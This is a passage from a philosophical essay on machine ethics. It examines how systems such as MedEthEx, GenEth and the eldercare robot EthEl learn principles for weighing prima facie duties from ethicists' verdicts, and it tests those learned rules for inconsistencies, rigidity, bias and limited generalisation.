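Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from training each one on only sixty answers, rather than from changes in the person's judgments. When the researchers repeated the exercise with an imaginary person who always followed one strict rule, the models still agreed on only 88% to 89% of pairs.

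*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with eight features and 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models trained on the least stable people's answers were also less accurate at predicting them. For one type of neural network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for these people than for the most stable people.

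Some people relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. If they were getting tired, we should prefer their earlier answers, but if they were working out what they thought, we should prefer the later ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that we cannot tell which was happening from the choices alone.

The participants were not ethicists, and experts may be more consistent. But the result matters for the Andersons' systems because MedEthEx has no way to allow for an ethicist whose answer to the same case varies. Three of its four training cases (virus, chemotherapy and surgery) are fairly close calls. If an ethicist had a 13% chance of departing from her usual answer in each, the chance that she would do so at least once would be about one in three. A single reversed verdict can change several of MedEthEx's answers.

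GenEth would have a different problem. If an ethicist entered the same case twice with different verdicts, it would report a contradiction, and she might add a feature to explain a difference that came only from a change in her mood.

### Reasoning that fixed weights miss

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about how they would allocate kidneys. Many said that giving each feature a weight best matched their own thinking. They could say which features mattered more, but not by how much, and the reasons they gave for particular choices often did not fit a weighted sum.

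Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or similar adjustments. Some cared whether a patient had any children but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. A system that receives only the differences between patients can't distinguish no children versus one from one versus two, because the difference is 1 in both cases. MedEthEx's duty differentials have the same weakness.

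Other participants let one feature change the importance of another. Two thought that having children should count only if the children or the patient were young. In an example from Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, having five or ten children may be a reason to give someone a kidney, but perhaps not if that person has been convicted of child abuse.

Cousins and colleagues built a model that allows for this kind of reasoning. For each feature, it learns a curve that assigns points to every value, instead of a single weight. The curve for number of children might give 0 points for no children and 3 points for one or more. The model adds up each patient's points and compares the totals. It can also learn different curves for different circumstances. One participant, for example, considered the years of life a patient would gain only if the patient had no dependents.

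A model with curves removes one of the oldest obstacles to using weights. Weights fit MedEthEx's training cases if full autonomy gets a high enough score, and such a model could learn that score from the verdicts. The designer would then supply only the order of the intensity levels, and the cases would determine the distances between them. Unlike MedEthEx's rule, the model also cannot rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

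The model could even handle the case of the prison governor's two guards. It scores each option before comparing them, so a circumstance that both options share does not cancel out. Someone would still have to add "the task is a punishment" to the list, but the model could then learn one curve in which pleasure raises an option's score and another in which pleasure lowers it.

Cousins and colleagues tested their model on 55 people from the studies by Boerstler and colleagues, with a separate model for each person. The table gives the average accuracy on choices that the models had not seen:

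| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% |
| Learned curves | 90% | 90% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% |

The curves did no better than plain weights in the first study and only one point better in the second, which is too small a difference to mean much. They helped more with five simulated people programmed to use rules such as thresholds, raising accuracy from 85% to 89%. The real participants may use such rules less often than the interviews suggest. There was also little room for improvement, since no model can perfectly predict people who change their answers.

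The two most flexible learners did worse than the weighted sum in both studies. Imposing structure on the model helps when each person gives at most a few hundred answers, so accuracy alone gives no reason to abandon weights here. The better argument for curves is that they show how a person may be thinking, which someone who does not get a kidney might reasonably want to know.

### What a neural network noticed

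Flexible learners need a lot of data to show what a fixed list is missing. Agrawal and colleagues used 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups contain up to 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor, a criminal or a dog.

Their first model gives each kind of character a value and saves the group with the higher total. A second uses only two principles, one against swerving and one against saving people who are crossing illegally. A third combines the first two models and has 22 weights. The researchers also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers on the same basic facts.

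| Model | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Both combined | 75.6% |
| Both combined, after adding features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Best possible | 80.4% |

The last figure is below 100% because people answer the same dilemma differently, so even a model that always predicts the majority's choice is often wrong about individuals.

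The network did worse than the weighted models with small amounts of data, but beat the best of them by 1.2 percentage points with all the data. Using a list that researchers had chosen by hand therefore worsened performance only slightly on average, but the errors clustered in particular kinds of dilemma.

In one kind of dilemma, the car is heading for a person crossing illegally and can swerve to hit an animal crossing legally. The combined model adds the penalty for swerving to the penalty for illegal crossing, and the total outweighs the difference in value between the person and the animal. In one such dilemma, it predicted that 70% of people would let the car hit the person, but only 30% did. The researchers added a principle that favours humans over animals. They then added others, such as saving the young over the old, and combinations of principles, until the simple model predicted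 people's choices as well as the network did.

A person still had to name each new feature. The network's predictions showed which dilemmas the list handled badly, and the researchers worked out what those dilemmas had in common. Contradictions are supposed to work this way in GenEth too, but GenEth treats every verdict as equally trustworthy. The network improved on this because it had been trained on enough similar dilemmas to separate a real pattern from an oddity. In one dilemma, 99.4% of people were recorded as choosing to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, while in 44 similar dilemmas at most 25.5% did so. Agrawal and colleagues dismissed the odd result as noise, and the network had in effect discounted it too.

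Another of their findings illustrates the problem with subtracting one option from the other. Suppose people choose whether to save an old woman or a girl, and then choose again with another woman added to each side. The extra women cancel out, so a weighted sum must treat the two dilemmas alike. People treated them much alike when the girl's side was crossing legally, but when it was crossing illegally, they were less willing to save the girl if an adult was with her. They may have excused a child who was alone but expected an adult to know better.

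A follow-up experiment largely confirmed this. The researchers expected the extra adult to make a difference in four comparisons and found a difference in three.

Some patterns the network exposed don't belong on a list of duties. People were 11 to 28 percentage points less likely to save a criminal over a dog than to save other humans over a dog. Adding this preference to the model improves its predictions, but hardly anyone would conclude that a self-driving car ought to follow it.

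### Scoring a chatbot's answers

Developers of language models face a similar choice between a fixed list and a free learner. They often use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which scores each possible answer. An unconstrained reward model scores the text directly, commonly using the Bradley–Terry formula. Others first rate an answer on fixed attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and length, and then learn how to combine the ratings. Some let the weights depend on the user's request.

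The structure resembles W.D.'s, with attributes in place of duties, and has a similar benefit. Developers can see whether an answer won for being correct or merely for being long.

But the attributes are not moral duties. An answer can be very helpful to someone planning a crime, and nobody has a prima facie duty to write at length. Harmlessness, which some developers also rate, comes closest to one of Ross's duties. A model that learns to trade correctness against length is learning people's preferences about answers, which are only partly moral.

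### Learning an order of reasons

A system can also learn to resolve conflicts without weights. In 2022, Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed that a machine could acquire priorities among reasons case by case, as courts do through precedent. When a court decides a case, it treats the reason for its decision as stronger than the reasons on the other side, and later courts have to respect that ranking.

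Baum and colleagues build on Horty's logic to design a reinforcement learning agent, which learns to act in ways that earn rewards. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. If it enters a square on the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water, and people in the water drown unless someone helps them. The agent has two moral rules, which are to wait if someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning. When it cannot do both, the rescue rule has priority. A filter that Baum and colleagues call a moral shield removes every action that conflicts with the agent's obligations, and the agent pursues its reward with the actions that remain.

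The agent learns both the rules and their order from a moral judge. When it breaks an obligation, the judge tells it what it should have done and why. For example, the judge might say that the agent should have rescued someone because that person was drowning, which tells the agent directly that drowning is a reason for rescue. GenEth receives only the verdict, which makes it hard to infer which way each duty counts. Learning from stated reasons is also closer to Ross's account of how people come to know their duties.

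Applying the same logic to MedEthEx's four training cases shows how much the reasons add. We have to treat each level of intensity as a separate fact, such as "the refusal is fully autonomous" or "a significant benefit is at stake". The antibiotic verdict then means that a fully autonomous refusal outranks both harm and a significant benefit. The virus verdict means that a refusal that is not fully autonomous outranks a small benefit, and the surgery verdict means that a significant benefit outranks such a refusal. If the judge in the chemotherapy case says that the doctor should try again because of the harm, then harm also outranks a refusal that is not fully autonomous.

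This order gives the same answers as MedEthEx's rule in all 18 cases, including the two that MedEthEx settled through its preference for general clauses. Here the judge settles those two by naming harm as the reason, and that one-word explanation replaces a fifth verdict.

A strict order of duties needs little data. Ross's seven duties make only 21 pairs, so one verdict on each pair would be enough to rank them all. But reasons in such an order do not add up. If fidelity ranks above gratitude and above self-improvement, it also prevails over both together, whereas on Ross's view the two together might outweigh fidelity. The order also ignores intensity unless the designers list each level as a separate fact. Without separate facts, the agent on the bridge treats one drowning person and five as the same reason.

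Horty's framework can address part of this. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes a fixed order of reasons from a variable one, in which further reasons determine the order. For example, a promise might usually rank above a small favour, but not if someone obtained the promise by deceit. A variable order lets priorities depend on the situation, but it gives the system more to learn.

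Baum and colleagues left the evaluation of their design to later work, so their paper does not show how many corrections such an agent would need or whether its priority order would work in unfamiliar situations. The designers also have to specify which facts the agent can notice and which actions count as waiting or rescuing.

They plan to explore replacing the human judge with a program that applies a higher-level moral principle or theory. A utilitarian judge, for example, could correct the agent whenever it failed to produce the most good. The agent would learn an order of reasons that approximated utilitarianism without adding up the good each action produced. On Wallach's account of the distinction, this could count as bottom-up because the agent would form its own order of reasons to meet the theory's standard, even though every correction would come from a theory someone had chosen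 in advance.

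## Which objections to programmed theories remain

If the judge who trains a machine applies utilitarianism, someone had to choose that theory, and people who reject it will object to the machine. Critics of top-down designs also say that a theory's rules can conflict, that nobody can write morality as a procedure, that a fixed procedure cannot adapt, and that its terms are too vague to apply. The Andersons designed their method mainly to resolve conflicts between duties, but it affects the other objections too.

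### Choosing a theory

Song and Yeung argue in *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* that disagreement about the right moral theory remains a problem for the Andersons' systems. They see no good reason to think that a theory of prima facie duties is better than its rivals. A utilitarian could therefore object to MedEthEx, just as a follower of Ross could object to Jeremy.

The Andersons prefer Ross's theory partly because it allows for "needed exceptions", such as breaking a trivial promise to prevent a serious accident. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, object on behalf of utilitarianism that this begs the question. A moral theory should help us decide whether the exceptions people ordinarily make are justified, so simply allowing them is not a reason to prefer a theory.

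Their alternative is satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. On this theory, happiness is the only thing good in itself, and an action is right if its expected results are good enough, even if they are not the best possible. They imagine a robot called HedonMed that follows it. HedonMed would treat a patient's sense of control as part of the patient's welfare, so it would usually respect refusals. When it lacked the time or information to finish its calculations, it would use rules of thumb much like Ross's duties.

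At first, HedonMed and EthEl would behave alike, because Lucas and Comstock would also use expert judgements to set HedonMed's initial values. They expect the two to diverge later, for instance when a patient's refusal is fully autonomous. As they understand EthEl, it would never override such a refusal, whereas HedonMed would on the rare occasions when the patient's welfare required it.

An ethicist who sided with HedonMed could reverse the verdict in the antibiotic case, and MedEthEx would then learn a rule that ignores autonomy. Part of the disagreement about theories therefore becomes a disagreement about cases, which narrows the dispute because people with different theories often agree about cases.

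Training on different verdicts can't resolve every part of the disagreement. Lucas and Comstock describe a doctor who could relieve Paul's mild pain with medication that Peter needs to survive. Under their theory, the doctor should leave Paul in pain. MedEthEx records harm, benefit and autonomy for only one patient, so it couldn't learn from any verdict to take Peter into account. The designers set that limit when they drew up the list of duties.

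Anderson and colleagues defend Ross's list of duties by arguing that it captures how a person's obligations can conflict, which single-principle theories miss. They add that the list can change.

Promises are Ross's best evidence for the first part. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Under a theory that only adds up the good, we should break the promise, but Ross doubts that we think about promises this way.

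But ordinary judgement does not always favour Ross. In a case from the philosopher W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin by four o'clock the next day, and Peter then catches an illness that means he will never play again. The promise no longer seems to bind Chuck. A utilitarian can explain this easily, since a new string would do no good. Ross has to say that both men tacitly assumed the promise would lapse in such circumstances. Ross's list of duties captures some judgements that simpler theories miss, but its advantage is smaller than the Andersons suggest.

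Even philosophers who share Ross's general approach disagree about which duties belong on the list. Ross argued that justice and self-improvement fall under the duty to produce good, which reduces his seven duties to five. David Phillips would drop nonmaleficence as well, while other critics would add a duty to tell the truth or to give priority to the worst off. A designer who followed Phillips would give MedEthEx no separate score for harm, although harm is one of the two things that can justify trying again under its learned rule. Designers can revise an open list in response to such arguments, but they still have to decide which arguments are right.

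Song and Yeung propose to avoid choosing a single theory by programming many into one machine. The machine would apply a theory's rule only when the information the rule needs is available or easy to obtain and calculate. They expect this condition to exclude full utilitarian calculations in most real situations. They admit that two rules could still apply at once and require conflicting actions.

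I find their selection principle less convincing than the Andersons' list. A theory is no more likely to be right because the information it needs is easy to get. If two dilemmas differed only in how good the machine's data was, it might follow a different theory in each.

The Andersons have a better defence, which does not depend on Ross being right. In *Robot Be Good*, their Scientific American article about EthEl, they write that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) add that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. A utilitarian and a follower of Ross could then accept the same medication reminders for different reasons.

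In such areas of agreement, learning from agreed cases considerably reduces the objection but does not remove it, because somebody still chooses whose interests and which duties to include. These areas may also be smaller than they look. The Andersons give EthEl's task as an example of one, but HedonMed's designers already disagree with them about some of the patients.

### Conflicts between duties

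A designer can prevent conflicts between rules by ranking them strictly. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which are ranked this way, a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the other laws. The Andersons point to Asimov's story *The Bicentennial Man*, in which bullies order a robot to dismantle himself. He has to comply, however pointless the order is, because obedience ranks above self-protection.

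MedEthEx's rule has no such order, because which duty prevails depends on the case. This flexibility is a real improvement on a fixed ranking.

In Philosophy Now, the Andersons call the lack of a rule for conflicts the "decision principle problem" and say that a theory of prima facie duties cannot be consistent and complete until someone solves it. Anderson and colleagues claim a solution "at least in a constrained domain", and Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, limit their claim similarly. The claim holds for MedEthEx's 18 cases, since the rule recommends exactly one action in each.

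Anderson and colleagues also planned to test whether the rule works in other dilemmas involving the same three duties. We can check part of this by hand. Each differential runs from –4 to 4, so there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible combinations. In one, the two actions tie on every duty. The other 728 form 364 pairs of opposites, because reversing the order of the two actions reverses the sign of each differential.

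| What the rule does | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Prefers one action only | 289 |
| Ranks each action above the other | 75 |
| Prefers neither action | 0 |

The rule always ranks at least one action as preferable, so it is complete over the whole range. But it is inconsistent in about a fifth of the comparisons.

Some of these comparisons are easy. Suppose two drugs would do a patient equal good and respect his wishes equally, but the first would also prevent a mild complication. The differentials for the first drug are (1, 0, 0), which satisfy clause 3 of the rule. The differentials for the second are (–1, 0, 0), which satisfy clause 2, because that clause allows an action to be one point worse on harm. The rule therefore ranks each drug above the other, even though the first is better.

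The problem with the drugs never arises in MedEthEx's own dilemma, where the two actions always differ by at least two points on autonomy.

The Andersons could repair this. An automatic consistency check would find the problem, and an ethicist could then enter the two drugs as a training case, which would force the program to tighten clause 2. Learning removes the objection about conflicts for one dilemma, but designers may have to resolve the conflicts between duties again for the next one, even if the duties stay the same.

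### Did Ross leave room for a rule?

Some critics think that nobody can turn morality into a procedure. Song and Yeung distinguish two versions of this objection. There may be no principles that capture morality, as Dancy holds, or there may be correct principles that no machine can carry out. A utilitarian machine, for example, would have to list every option and calculate its expected results, which requires knowing the probability of each outcome and measuring everyone's welfare on a common scale.

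Learning from cases makes the practical problem easier. MedEthEx needs only three rough scores for each action, although a health worker still has to predict what the treatment will do.

The objection in principle is more awkward for the Andersons, because Ross seems to have held a version of it himself. In *The Right and the Good*, he writes that "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down" for comparing how stringent our prima facie duties are. He quotes Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception, which for Ross means our sense of what we ought to do in the particular circumstances, after the fullest reflection we can manage. He calls this sense highly fallible, but the only guide we have.

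MedEthEx's learned principle is a rule for comparing duties. It either adds to Ross's theory a rule he was unable to find or replaces that theory with one he rejected.

There is a good case that learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts completes Ross's theory. Ross's wording is cautious, and he offers some generalisations himself. He thinks duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and return services are especially stringent, and he ranks not harming others above helping them. He also treats the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics, which a theorist should compare and clear of contradictions. Looking for a principle that fits ethicists' verdicts is a similar project. The learned rule also covers only 18 versions of one medical dilemma, so it is hardly a general rule about duty.

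Ross's theory may also need completing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Rawls's complaint that a view with several principles and no way of weighing them is only "half a conception". Rawls put his own principles of justice in a strict order, with basic rights first. The entry suggests Ross could reply that such an order forbids violating a right even trivially when doing so would bring a massive benefit to the worst off. The Andersons borrowed Rawls's method but not his strict order. Their rule lets the outcome depend on how much is at stake, which is closer to Ross.

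The case for replacement rests on what Ross says about particular acts. Ross (1930, ch. 2, *What Makes Right Acts Right?*) writes that no principle lets us conclude that an act is right on the whole from the ways in which it is prima facie right or wrong. He compares this to judging a poem, where we do not work out its overall beauty by reasoning from a list of its merits and defects.

MedEthEx derives the better action from the scores and the learned clauses by resolution, an automatic method of proving theorems. Ross thought that an act's rightness depends on its whole nature, but three scores leave out most of that nature.

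A defender of MedEthEx could answer that Ross denied that verdicts follow from *self-evident* premises. The learned principle is not self-evident. It generalises from fallible verdicts, so its conclusions are fallible too, and the defender need not claim more certainty for them than Ross allowed.

This answer is partly fair, but there is still a difference in who makes the final decision. According to Ross, a doctor who has thought carefully about a patient and believes the rule gives the wrong answer should act on that judgement. MedEthEx allows this because it only gives advice. EthEl acts on the rule without anyone first reflecting on the particular patient. I think an adviser like MedEthEx can reasonably count as an aid to Ross's theory, while a robot like EthEl replaces the part of the theory that Ross left to judgement.

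The Andersons would regard that replacement as an improvement, because they think relying on intuition lets people rationalise whatever they want to do. Ross has a partial reply: his utilitarian rivals have the same weakness, though this doesn't remove it from his own theory. Moore's theory, for example, sometimes requires people to weigh knowledge against pleasure, and they have only their opinion to go on.

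The Andersons' method does make rationalising harder. It still relies on intuition, but the ethicists give their verdicts in advance, about patients they will never meet. They have less to gain from a particular answer than a tired doctor who may be looking for a reason to stop arguing. The doctor can still get around the rule by scoring the patient's refusal as fully autonomous, because MedEthEx then recommends accepting it however severe the harm. However, that score can be recorded, so a colleague could question it.

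Learning the weights does not make vague terms precise. Someone still has to decide where "some harm" ends and "severe harm" begins, and which refusals count as "fully autonomous". Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, describe the same difficulty with codes of conduct for customer service, which require honesty and empathy without specifying what these involve in a particular conversation. Their chatbot learns more specific rules from examples, but its trainer still has to decide whether an answer exploits a customer's emotions.

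### EthEl at work

EthEl is open to the objection that a fixed set of rules cannot adapt to new situations. According to Scientific American, the learning happens while the designers develop the software, and they then encode the finished principle in the robot. After that, the robot applies it like any other programmed rule.

The Andersons tried this on Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao can walk to a patient, bring the medication, talk to the patient and email the overseer. The overseer enters the details about timing and harm, as well as how much good the medication could do and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot updates its scores as time passes. It gives a reminder once the principle favours reminding, and it notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

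Companies now sell robots that do similar work. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) found no evidence of ethical reasoning abilities in commercial eldercare robots. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe ElliQ, a tabletop companion that tracks a user's medications and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

Lucas and Comstock illustrate EthEl's behaviour with a patient called Edith. An hour after her medication is due, a delay is still harmless. Reminding her gets a score of (0, 0, –1) and not reminding her gets (0, 0, 2), so the robot stays quiet. As the danger grows, the score for reminding her rises to (1, 1, –1) and then to (2, 2, –1).

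They describe EthEl as adding up the three numbers and choosing the action with the higher total. The rule that MedEthEx learned works differently and can give a different answer in Edith's case. Suppose that not reminding her still scores 2 for autonomy, and that its scores for harm and benefit are the opposite of those for reminding her. When the danger is greatest, reminding totals 3 and not reminding totals –2, so a robot that added the numbers would remind her. Under the learned rule, the differentials for reminding are (4, 4, –3), the same as for trying again in the antibiotic case, so the robot should leave her alone. If her refusal were not fully autonomous, not reminding would score only 1 for autonomy, and under the rule the robot should remind her as soon as any harm was at stake.

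The right action therefore depends on whether Edith's refusal is fully autonomous, but the information the Andersons list for the overseer to enter includes nothing about her reasons for refusing. They assume only that the patient is a competent adult. When they state EthEl's principle in Scientific American, they also leave out the condition that the refusal must be less than fully autonomous. They write there that a robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

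The robot would then remind a patient with long-standing religious objections to take the medication, and later report to the doctor. MedEthEx would have recommended that a health worker accept the same refusal. The Andersons may have simplified the principle for a magazine, but the robot could not apply the full version without information about the patient's reasons, whereas a nurse who heard the patient's explanation could stop asking.

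EthEl's rigidity is useful because an overseer who knows its rule can predict when it will send an email. HedonMed would be more flexible, because it would keep revising its values as it gathered information. But Lucas and Comstock expect it eventually to give counterintuitive answers, and its main restraint would be its knowledge that people would switch it off if a decision seemed inhumane enough. Many families would probably prefer EthEl, because its rule stays the same.

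### Adding cases instead of rewriting the theory

The Andersons have a better answer to the charge of rigidity: people can correct a learned rule without starting again. If MedEthEx gives bad advice, an ethicist can enter the case with the right verdict and let the program search for a new rule. That rule must also fit the earlier verdicts, so the correction cannot silently undo them. By contrast, when Jeremy recommends violating someone's rights, the fault lies in the theory, and the designer has to amend or replace it.

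Dyoub and colleagues show how such revisions work in their chatbot:

| Example | Trainer's verdict | What the program then treats as unethical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | Unethical | Every answer |
| An answer with supporting evidence | Acceptable | Answers without supporting evidence |
| Telling customers they will get fat without the product, which exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | No change |
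| An answer that exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Acceptable | Answers that lack evidence or spread a false belief |

The trainer can read each revision and see which case led to it. Someone who edited a theory by hand would have to check separately whether the new wording still gave the right answers in the old cases.

But the quality of a rule depends on the cases entered so far. After one example, the program classified every answer a salesperson could give as unethical. After four, it allowed answers that exploit emotions as long as they spread no false belief, even though Dyoub and colleagues say it is unethical to manipulate customers by making them afraid or sad. Further examples could fix this, but the trainer would have to notice the problem first. The researchers ran the program on a small set of examples and left tests in real conversations for later.

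A correction can also have wide effects, as reversing the antibiotic verdict does, so an ethicist has to check more than the case that prompted it. Some corrections do not come from cases. An ethicist could not enter Ross's argument for shortening his list of duties as a verdict about a patient, and MedEthEx's search could not have produced that argument.

Learning therefore makes it easier to replace one version of a rule with a better one, but it does not make each version more flexible. To correct a mistake once EthEl is in use, someone has to notice it, return to the design stage, train a new principle and install it in every robot. Song and Yeung point out that when many machines share the same faulty program, their moral failures are likely to be more systematic than those of individual people. A nurse who misjudges one refusal may judge the next one correctly, but until the update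 arrives, every EthEl will handle that kind of refusal in the same wrong way.

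## Which objections to learned morality remain

Critics of bottom-up designs say that a machine that learned its ethics from examples may contain nothing a person can read, so it may be impossible to find out why every copy of a robot makes the same mistake. They also say that the machine may fail in cases unlike its examples and may pick up the prejudices of the people who judged them, and that a record of what people think is right cannot establish what is right. The Andersons' systems can be defended well against the charge of opacity, but they are more vulnerable to the other objections.

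### Reading the learned rule

In *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, Song and Yeung classify the Andersons' work as a hybrid in which machine learning ranks the duties, and say the ranking is opaque because nobody knows the parameters behind it.

That would be a fair complaint about a neural network, but inductive logic programming produces a list of conditions that anyone can read. From the six driving cases, Anderson and Anderson obtained a rule with five clauses. An action is preferable to the alternative if its duty differentials satisfy any one of them:

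| Clause | Condition | Training cases it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane | Staying in lane at least 1 | The driver goes in and out of the lane |
| Collision | Prevention of collision at least 1 | There is a bale of hay ahead and a vehicle close behind |
| Harm | Prevention of imminent harm at least 1 | The driver is speeding to hospital; there is a person in front of the car |
| Speed | Keeping within the speed limit at least 1, prevention of imminent harm at least –1 | The driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit |
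| Autonomy | Staying in lane, respect for driver autonomy, keeping within the speed limit and prevention of imminent harm each at least –1 | The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object |

There are no other parameters. GenEth also draws a graph that links each clause to its cases. If a car took over from a speeding driver and someone complained, an engineer could find the speed clause, trace it to the case of a driver who was greatly exceeding the limit, and ask an ethicist whether the two cases were really alike.

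A reader can see from the rule that its speed clause tolerates being one point worse on imminent harm, but there is no moral reason for that number. The search raised the bound only as far as the training cases required.

The rule also doesn't specify how the car would detect imminent harm. In the example, a person supplied the scores. A real car would have to estimate them from its sensors, probably with a neural network, and an engineer might then be unable to explain a particular score. Song and Yeung's own design has the same weakness, since programmed rules make the moral decision but machine learning calculates the quantities those rules use.

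The strength of the objection depends on which learner the designers choose, and it is stronger against some of the later systems. People can inspect METHAD's weights, but its nodes keep feeding into one another, so a single weight explains little about the final recommendation. The neural networks that researchers fitted to people's choices between kidney patients are even harder to interpret.

### A contradiction in the driving rule

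Because the driving rule is readable, anyone can test it on cases that GenEth was never given. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian who has stepped into the road, and the car would steer back into the lane if it took control. Taking control scores 2 higher on staying in lane and 2 lower on preventing imminent harm.

The car should take control according to the lane clause but leave the driver alone according to the harm clause, so the rule ranks each action above the other.

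Song and Yeung argue that no amount of training can guarantee correct future decisions, because a new situation may contain a morally relevant feature that the training data lacked. But the driving rule fails even without a new feature, because none of GenEth's training cases involved a conflict between lane-keeping and imminent harm, although its vocabulary already includes both.

Anderson and Anderson describe the rule as complete and consistent with respect to its training cases, and the method guarantees nothing more. None of the six cases required the search to limit the lane clause.

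In this dilemma, taking control is normally two points worse on respect for the driver's autonomy. With the ranges in the example, the other four differentials can combine in 9 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 3,645 ways. The rule recommends both actions in 2,575 of these (71%) and exactly one action in the rest. Many of the combinations may never occur on a road, but a driver swerving around a pedestrian is ordinary. MedEthEx's rule also contradicts itself, though only outside the dilemma it was built for.

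Even if the Andersons called this a tie, the answer would still be wrong, because protecting a pedestrian matters more than keeping to the lane. They could call it a tie because GenEth starts from a rule under which every action is preferable to every other, which they interpret as ranking all actions equally.

Ties of this kind also prevent the rule from producing an order. Suppose the car has three options that differ only in the following scores:

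| Option | Staying in lane | Prevention of imminent harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in lane without braking | 1 | –2 |
| Stay in lane and brake | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve | –1 | 2 |

Under the rule, braking is better than not braking, but swerving ties with both. In their 2015 paper, which reprints the rule unchanged, Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can sort actions into groups of equal rank. That is impossible here because swerving would have to share a rank with both braking and not braking, which differ in rank.

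A possible reply is that another case would repair the rule. An ethicist could add the case of the swerving driver with the verdict "leave the driver in control". It differs from the drifting-driver case only in imminent harm, so the program would have to add a condition on harm to the lane clause. The lowest bound that works for this condition is –1, and with it the rule gives the right verdict in the new case.

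The repair is small, though. If staying in the lane is worse by only one point on imminent harm, the revised rule still recommends both actions. The number of contradictory combinations falls from 2,575 to 2,035, which is still 56% of all combinations in the dilemma. Each further repair needs another verdict, because the search changes a bound only by the minimum needed.

Someone also has to notice the gap. A program could do this, since it can check a few thousand combinations almost instantly, and GenEth already has a help feature that suggests what type of case might refine the principle. But the program cannot supply the verdicts. Ethicists would readily agree about the pedestrian, but perhaps not about how much speeding justifies overriding a driver, and the Andersons don't want machines to decide where ethicists disagree.

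Designers could instead guarantee consistency in advance, for example by adopting weights or ranking the clauses, but the guarantee would then come from the scaffold. Nor would consistency make the answers correct, since a car that always kept to its lane would be perfectly consistent and sometimes wrong.

### Whose verdicts the system learns

Song and Yeung also object that the learned ranking probably contains the prejudices of ordinary people. This misdescribes the Andersons' systems, which learn from ethicists. Hooker and Kim report that the Andersons think long and deep reflection on ethics produces expertise, and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas.

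But the same worry may apply to ethicists. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites several studies which found that professional ethicists' judgements are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as those of lay people. Some of this research concerns order effects, in which people judge a case differently depending on which case they saw before it. The order of the cases doesn't affect MedEthEx's search, but that would be little protection if the order had already affected the ethicist's verdicts.

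A short list of duties blocks some prejudices. MedEthEx has nowhere to enter a patient's race or income, so its rule cannot refer to them, but they can still influence the scores. A health worker who underestimates poor patients might be quicker to decide that a poor patient's refusal rests on a misunderstanding, and the program would then recommend trying again to change the patient's mind. Someone could detect this bias by comparing different patients' scores, but not by reading the rule.

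Another objection concerns authority, because a few ethicists can settle a principle that many robots will then apply to people who never chose those ethicists. The Andersons call for a consensus among ethicists, which would be a better basis than one person's opinion, but a larger group may not agree with a consensus reached by a few.

### What the 2014 test measured

Anderson and Anderson tested for agreement using what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They then compared the ethicists' answers with those from GenEth's principles.

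The five ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of them, the project's own ethicist, agreed on all 28 questions. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. The other four disagreed with the system on three, three, four and seven questions. No question had a majority against the system.

This result is respectable, and it shows that the principles were not peculiar to one philosopher. But 17 of the 28 questions were training cases. GenEth builds its rules to match the verdicts on those cases, so these questions tested whether other ethicists shared the project's verdicts. Only the 11 new questions tested whether the rules generalise.

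The four outside ethicists gave 44 answers to the new questions and disagreed with the system 17 times across the new and training cases. Their agreement on new cases could therefore be anywhere from 61%, if all 17 disagreements were on new cases, to 100%, if all were on training cases. The overall percentage does not narrow this range. Since each dilemma has two possible actions, guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

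Even perfect agreement on new cases would not show that learning produced the agreement. Before GenEth can answer a question, someone has to decide which features matter and how strongly each is present, and these decisions may account for most of the agreement.

The driving cases suggest that the features and scores already point towards the answers. A weighted sum also fits all six verdicts, with equal weights for every duty except autonomy, which must count for slightly less. Someone could write that rule in a minute, without any learning.

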